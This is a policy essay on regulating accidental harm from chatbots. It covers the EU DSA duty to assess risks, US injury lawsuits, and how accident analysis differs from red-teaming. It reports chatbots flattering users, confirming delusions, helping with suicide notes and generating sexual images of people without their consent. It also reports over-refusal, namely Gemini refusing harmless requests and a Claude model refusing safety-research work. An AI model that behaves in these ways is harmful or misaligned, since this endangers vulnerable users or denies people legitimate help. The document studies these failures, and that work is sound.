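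X's reports seem to give the Commission a strong case. Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports X had produced and found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and the controls on it as "managed". Her full study is still forthcoming, but the reports are public.

X might argue that its assessment need not cover Grok because Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle concluded that each of the three variants of Grok is either part of X or a "related system", which Article 34 also covers. If the Commission disagreed, a company could keep a risky feature out of its assessment by having a sister company run it.

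### Accident or misuse?

In January 2026, Elon Musk, who controls X, wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Holding the user responsible is partly right, because someone who asks a chatbot to undress a stranger acts deliberately, so the harm is not accidental.

The introduction to the EU's Digital Services Act tells companies to assess risks from "potential misuses" by their users as well as from their own designs, so a company has to consider what people are likely to do with its tool.

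In this case, users were very likely to ask Grok to undress people in photographs. Apps that did this already existed and were known to be in demand. A user could make the request in a public reply to somebody else's photograph, and Grok would post the result there. Vergnolle also cites an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of 2025. Before launch, a product team could have calculated that if only one in 1,000 of that many users tried this once a month, there would be 83,500 attempts a month.

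What users did is therefore best described as foreseeable misuse, but it is less clear whether X meant to prevent it. Vergnolle writes that Grok's safeguards were "not missing by accident" and that the company had removed them or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. She cites a report that the company's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If X expected these images and accepted them, its part in the harm wasn't accidental either. The Commission doesn't have to settle that, because the duty to assess is the same whether a company was careless or knowingly accepted the harm.

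An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced the existing ones. A ban spares regulators from having to argue about what the company should have foreseen, but lawmakers could write this one only after they had seen the harm. The next harmful feature will probably do something no ban covers, and then, of the two rules, only the duty to assess risks could help.

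### How much of ChatGPT the DSA covers

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which places it in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so the extra duties did not yet apply in early December. Search Engine Journal points out that designation is not a finding of wrongdoing.

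ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. But most people use ChatGPT mainly to chat, which doesn't always involve a web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision doesn't appear to separate search from chat.

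Vermeulen and Lemoine, who work for AWO, an agency that advises on technology policy, see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine. The same phrase matters for Grok, so the Commission's decision on X could affect how much of ChatGPT OpenAI has to assess. On a narrow reading, OpenAI would assess the harm from a wrong answer about medicine that ChatGPT found on the web, but perhaps not the harm to someone who talks to ChatGPT every night as a companion. OpenAI could have to assess a new memory default or a warmer personality before launch if the phrase is read broadly.

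The designation also lets approved outside researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. Their research could eventually provide independent figures on emotional reliance, since most of the figures so far come from the company.

### American lawsuits after the harm

In the United States, people who blame a chatbot for an injury or death usually claim negligence and strict product liability. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful.

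Under a well-known formula for reasonable care, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, a company should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. Suppose the memory feature would seriously harm 200 users a year, at an average loss of $100,000 each, and that monitoring across conversations would prevent half of these cases. The monitoring would avoid $10 million of harm a year, so a company that refused to spend $5 million on it would look negligent. Juries rarely calculate this explicitly, but the formula shows why a developer needs some estimate of how often a feature will cause harm.

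Strict liability applies only to products, and courts have traditionally not counted ideas as products. In 1991, for example, an appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on its chatbots. The company argued, among other things, that the chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas or expression in the conversations. She was not prepared to hold, at that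 stage, that the output was speech.

That line is hard to draw for accidental harm from a chatbot. Switching memory on for everyone is a design choice, while a single flattering sentence looks like expression. A tendency to flatter, which comes from how the company trained the model, has elements of both. The ruling doesn't settle how to classify such a tendency, and other courts don't have to follow it. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

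Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that the company rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to launch before a Google event, and that it designed features such as memory and human-like empathy to make users dependent. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It blames misuse, and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he got round its safeguards, and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement on such cases because, it says, the first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

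Under California law, misuse is a defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI published an estimate of how many of its users were suicidal in October 2025, so it would now find it hard to argue that misuse by suicidal users in general was unforeseeable. But Adam Raine died six months before that estimate, so his parents will need evidence of what the company knew earlier.

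Many more suits have followed. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes one in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers another, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

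Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. This avoids some of the argument over whether ChatGPT is a product, because the states can point to what OpenAI told parents. The states also present sycophancy as a way of building dependency, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

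A California court has brought many of the private cases together in one proceeding. As of early December 2026, none of the ChatGPT suits appears to have reached a verdict, so the claims about the company in the complaints are still allegations.

### What a developer has to write down

| | EU Digital Services Act | American lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Written assessment before launch | Required for a designated service if the feature is likely to have a critical impact | Generally not required |
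| Who reads it | The Commission and auditors, and later the public in an edited version | The other side's lawyers, if the case gets that far |
| What the other side has to show | That the assessment or the safeguards were missing or inadequate | In an injury case, a defect or carelessness that caused the harm |
| Who receives the money | The EU | The people harmed, or the state in a state's case |

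American law imposes some specific duties. Since January 2026, for example, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a published protocol for responding to suicidal users. The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models, but it concentrates on a short list of extreme risks.

The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a good reason to look for dangers, but a weaker reason to record them. The eight states cite whistleblowers and other internal critics as evidence that OpenAI should have known about the dangers of its products, so a cautious lawyer could advise staff to raise concerns by phone rather than in writing. A company that recorded a danger, tested for it and fixed it would have a much better defence. One that recorded it and launched anyway might be worse off than if it had written nothing, although under the DSA writing nothing can itself be a violation.

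Lawsuits can compensate victims. They can also force a company to hand over internal messages, which may be more candid than a report it wrote for a regulator.

### When assessments become paperwork

One objection to the DSA's approach is that companies will produce long documents but change very little. They write their own assessments, so they decide which dangers to include and how serious to call them.

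On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. Meta can still contest the finding. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk appeared in Meta's first four annual assessments and remained largely unchanged, while users saw millions of scam advertisements billions of times. X's "low risk" rating for child abuse material is at least as troubling.

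The Commission took a more favorable view in November 2025. Its first joint report with national regulators described the platforms' risk management as generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. But the report drew on data from the platforms themselves, so it offers only modest reassurance.

Even a poor or missing assessment can help a regulator. Meta's four reports make it hard for the company to claim it didn't know about the scams, and TikTok's missing report gave the Commission a quick way to act. But people can wait years to benefit. The Commission opened the Meta case in April 2024 and had reached only a preliminary finding more than two and a half years later.

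If companies had to make predictions in their assessments, they would find it harder to rely on empty phrases such as "low risk", which can mean almost anything. For the memory feature, a company could predict that the chatbot will confirm a delusion across several conversations for fewer than 1 in 100,000 users a month, describe how it will measure this, and promise to switch memory off by default if the rate reaches twice that level. An auditor could then compare the prediction with what happened. The company might still choose a flattering measure, but after a year or two the auditor could see how often its predictions had been wrong.

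## How accident analysis differs from adversarial red-teaming

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes adversarial testing as evaluating a system under "deliberate attempts" to make it behave harmfully. Most accidents involve no such attempt, but a company assessing a feature before launch often already has a red team and may assume that its findings cover accidents too.

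Attackers search for faults, while ordinary users come across them by chance. If one strange request makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions, an attacker can find it, reuse it and publish it, so a single success is serious. A parent with a sick child almost certainly won't type that request. But the parent may encounter a fault that appears once in 10,000 ordinary conversations, and a red team could easily dismiss such a fault as a fluke.

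| | Red-teaming | Accident analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Who the testers imagine | An attacker | A typical or vulnerable user who wants the product to work |
| What they search for | The worst output anyone can obtain | What ordinary use produces, including harm that builds up from acceptable replies |
| What they count | Successful attacks | How many people the harm reaches and how badly it affects them |
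| How long the test runs | Usually until harmful output appears | As long as the harm takes to develop |
| What counts as a fix | The attack and its variations stop working | Fewer people come to harm, and the fix doesn't hurt others |

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, without establishing what a user would do with it. An accident analysis has to examine what the user does next, because the same bad advice may be harmless to one person and disastrous for another.

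### Two plans for a chatbot with voice

Suppose a company is adding a voice to its chatbot. Its red-team plan might begin like this:

- Attacker: a fraudster who wants the chatbot to sound like somebody's daughter.
- Goal: a recording that could pass for a particular real person.
- Measure: the share of attempts that succeed, and how much skill they take.
- Time: ten testers for two weeks.
- Fix: the successful attempts, and variations on them, now fail.

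The accident analysis would start with different people:

- Users: a parent asking about a child's medicine in a noisy kitchen, and a widower who talks to the chatbot every evening.
- Losses: the child gets the wrong dose, and the widower loses touch with his friends.
- Causes: the software hears "fifteen" as "fifty", and the voice is pleasant company at any hour.
- Measure: misheard numbers per 100,000 spoken questions about medicine, and time spent with other people, compared with a group that has only text.
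- Time: a week for the misheard numbers and at least six months for the friendships.
- Fix: fewer dosing errors and no loss of social contact, with a voice that is still useful to everyone else.

The red team would probably miss both accidents, because a fraudster has no reason to ask about medicine in a noisy kitchen or to call every evening for six months. The accident analysis would probably miss the fraud. The company needs both plans, and it shouldn't count a good result on one as evidence about the other. OpenAI's launch-blocking tests in April 2025 dealt mostly with malicious users and did not stop the release of a flattering model.

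### Red teams that play ordinary users

Some red teams look for accidents as well as attacks. Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain that its testers play both attackers and "benign" users who trigger harmful content unintentionally. They consider the benign case "probably worse" if the content is the same. They also criticize most AI safety research for assuming an attacker and overlooking the many ways systems fail by accident.

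In one red-teaming case study, testers talked to a chatbot as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended self-harm. In another, testers checked an image generator for gender bias by asking for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving anyone's gender. They made 50 images from each prompt and labelled the people by hand. Repeating each prompt let them estimate how often the bias appeared instead of relying on a single striking example, but only for the prompts they chose.

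The method still reflects its origins in security. The case study of the distressed user uses the same headings as a write-up of an attack and lists "Defense Evasion" as a tactic, though a grieving person isn't trying to evade anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that a team that finds one harmful response may still not know how likely similar prompts are to produce another.

Microsoft's newer guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, tells teams to include accidents in their threat models. It gives three examples of "accidental misuse," all of which could apply to the parent in the kitchen: overestimating the system, using its answers in a setting it wasn't designed for, and accepting errors because the design makes them hard to spot.

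The guidance also rejects ranking risks by impact multiplied by likelihood, since an event that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It ranks risks by impact alone and uses likelihood to choose the response, such as human review for rare, severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones. This should stop a team from dismissing a grave danger as unlikely, but it could leave a mild, slow harm near the bottom of the list no matter how many people it affects.

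### Harm from replies that are each acceptable

Suppose someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks a chatbot forty times a night whether the front door is locked. The chatbot gives a kind, reassuring answer each time, and the reassurance strengthens the compulsion. A red team that checks each reply against a content policy will find nothing wrong.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, argue that standard benchmarks and red-teaming can both miss this kind of harm because they focus on openly harmful replies, whereas the damage may come from validation and empathy, which people usually consider helpful. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues more broadly that because red-teaming began as an exercise in thinking like an enemy, it encourages people to see harm as something hostile actors impose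 and to pay less attention to problems that users meet every day.

The criticism is valid for red-teaming as companies often practise it, but red-teaming can be broader than that. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their framework "automated adversarial red teaming", even though it simulates vulnerable users and scores whole conversations. A tester who plays the person with the locked door for forty turns could find the problem.

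A red-teamer can't discover how often a failure happens in ordinary use, because the red-teamer is trying to make it happen. In the replay study by Williams and colleagues, prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were much worse than ordinary conversations at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common.

Red-teaming is good for showing that a harm is possible, but poor for estimating how common it will be. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, thought it could be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". *Reality Check* (2025) suggests combining it with field testing to see whether the weaknesses that attackers find also appear in regular use. A consultant quoted by Runyon, in *Human layer of AI*, likewise puts hazard analysis and red-teaming in the same safety process, and wants that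 process to have the power to delay a launch.

### Simulated teenagers and people in crisis

Researchers can't ethically give a flattering chatbot to somebody in a psychotic episode to see what happens. Several teams have instead used one language model to simulate the vulnerable user and another to grade the chatbot's replies.

Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six aims, such as seeking agreement or help with a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. On a scale of concern from 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. Simulated users without a mental health problem received significantly less worrying replies, so a test that used only healthy users would have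 missed much of the risk.

Concern also rose as conversations went on, most steeply with simulated mania and psychosis. When the researchers replaced the first seriously worrying reply with a calmer one, replies improved by about 0.4 points over the next five turns. This suggests that catching a bad turn early is worthwhile, though one correction has only a small effect.

These scores come from a test in which a simulated user was instructed to provoke a failure, and each conversation ended after ten turns or once the failure occurred. The scores can be used to rank chatbots, but not to estimate how many real people get bad replies. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

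*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 more recent chatbots with simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17, using 106 situations written by clinicians. At certain points, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, so that only the teenager's behaviour differed. For example, the teenager agrees to tell a parent in one copy and refuses in another.

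This design suits accident analysis well because a teenager who doesn't want to tell a parent isn't attacking the chatbot. When users refused outside help, the rate at which chatbots mishandled emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points. It rose by only 1.6 points when the chatbot's prompt included the user's age range and an instruction to put safety first.

Across all the safety criteria, that prompt cut the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Without it, the rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The prompt worked much better on some problems than on others. With or without it, chatbots failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time.

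The headline rates should be interpreted carefully because a chatbot was counted as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of the situation, which is how a red team counts failures. In the comparison between teenagers who accepted help and those who refused it, the failure rates without the prompt were 19.9% and 23.7%, respectively. These rates are probably closer to what one teenager would encounter in one conversation.

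Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real messages instead of simulated ones. They took 589 conversation excerpts from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and had newer models write the next reply in each. GPT-5.4 gave a type of reply linked to delusions, such as endorsing a false belief, in 15.6% of cases, compared with 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

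The original chatbots had done so in 86.2% of cases, but comparing the newer models with that figure overstates their improvement, because the researchers deliberately picked harmful stretches of conversation. When GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, answered the same messages again, it did so in only 50.3% of cases. The fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is therefore the fairer measure of progress.

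Moore and colleagues also showed that test length matters. Their main test used up to 20 messages. When they added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%, so a company that tested only short conversations would have seen the lower figure.

Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much larger simulation in August 2026, covering more than 50,000 conversations and 77 model versions. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most helped too readily with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been obvious. Some replies urged the user to seek support but also supplied the note, so a grader that checked only for a crisis line would have passed them.

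### How far simulated users resemble real ones

Developers of these simulations usually ask clinicians whether the conversations look realistic. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 annotators rated the realism 4.15 out of 5 on average. That is encouraging, but *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on another mental health test, warns against concluding much from such ratings, because clinicians may know therapy transcripts best and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist. *SimAI* (2026) adds that a simulated patient who seems realistic to professionals may behave for different reasons than a real one. SAFE-Teen did not have any teenagers check its simulated teenagers for realism.

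Simulated users look less realistic when compared with real users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated users the same tasks as people in 1,000 real conversations. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, playing a person suited to the task, wrote 2,102. Simulated users also tended to reveal more about themselves and give much more positive feedback, which made them easier for a chatbot to handle.

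*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing and also found a large gap between real and simulated users' behavior.

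These were mostly everyday tasks, so nobody can simply subtract 14 points from a mental health score. The error could even go the other way. A cooperative simulated patient who explains everything clearly makes a chatbot look too safe, but one told to provoke a failure may make it look too dangerous.

Transluce tried to reduce the gap with help from OpenAI and Anthropic, which scanned users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) based its 30 simulated people on 40 published sources about real cases. Both approaches are sensible, though published cases are probably more dramatic than typical ones.

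A simulated user also can't be harmed, so a simulation can show what a chatbot says to the widower but not whether he stops seeing his friends. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) found that simulated users responded only slightly to a sycophantic assistant, and warns against treating this as evidence that such an assistant is safe for people.

The best evidence that any such test predicts real behaviour comes from replaying ordinary conversations. Across 60 comparisons, Williams and colleagues' forecasts correlated at 0.91 with the rates of misbehaviour after launch. This correlation makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and even a rough forecast would get that order right. Nobody seems to have published a comparable check for simulated vulnerable users. A company could do one by recording its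 simulated failure rates before a launch and comparing them with the rates in real conversations afterwards.

The company Slingshot has published results from both red-teaming and real conversations for Ash, its mental health chatbot. Insel (2026), in *Chatbot Safety*, reports that Ash gave harmful responses to 6% of a set of subtle red-team prompts, compared with 42% for ChatGPT 5.2. Slingshot also examined 20,000 real conversations, and a language model flagged 800 of them as high risk. Ash's own safety classifier had caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the rest and found 80 more that were high risk. Ash had responded appropriately in all but three of those 80.

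Slingshot has an obvious interest in the result, and its count leaves out any unsafe conversations that the flagging model missed. But the figures show that the two measures can differ widely. The failure rate on difficult prompts was 6%, while clinicians found three unsafe conversations among 20,000, and nobody could have worked out either figure from the other.

### Safeguards that cause harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a fix may introduce new risks. A red team can easily miss these risks because it retests the original attack, and the new harm falls on people who weren't attacking the product.

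Google's Gemini image generator is a well-known early example. In February 2024, about three weeks after launch, Google stopped it from making pictures of people. The company had tuned it to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't always show players of the same ethnicity. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that this tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as people in a particular historical setting. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

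Google's tuning would probably have passed a bias test like Microsoft's, which used prompts about secretaries and bosses. Google also needed to test prompts for which variety would be wrong.

Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. A developer can measure it by sending requests that only look dangerous, such as a nurse's question about the maximum dose of a painkiller, and counting the refusals. In a conversation about suicide, an unhelpful reply can itself be a failure, which is partly why Moore and colleagues ran a refusal detector over their results.

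The models' scores show that a model can avoid bad replies and still rarely give good ones. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had the lowest rate of sycophancy (9.9%) and one of the lowest rates of delusion-linked replies (12.8%). Yet it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the cases where it should have, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. It isn't clear how much of this was due to refusals. But a company that counted only harmful outputs would have ranked Qwen3.5-9B among the safest models in the study.

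Refusals can hinder safety research. Mock and colleagues tried to use Claude Sonnet 5.5 to examine the chatbots' written reasoning about teenagers at risk, but the model refused, so they used the older Sonnet 5.

Other safeguards reduce one harm but increase another. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that making a chatbot more empathetic might lead to fewer openly harmful replies but more emotional dependence. A team that measured only the first effect would call the change an improvement. Showing a crisis line has become the standard safe response, but Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, says there is little evidence that it works. In the only study of uptake he knew of, about a third of users said they would follow the advice, and nobody checked how many did.

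A safeguard therefore needs its own accident analysis, like any other new feature. For the voice chatbot, the company could have the software read every number back before answering. That would catch the error when a parent said "fifteen" and the software heard "fifty", but it would also irritate people who asked for a recipe or a football score, and some would turn off the read-back before they asked about medicine. Reading back only doses would avoid most of the annoyance, if the software can recognise a question about medicine in a noisy kitchen.
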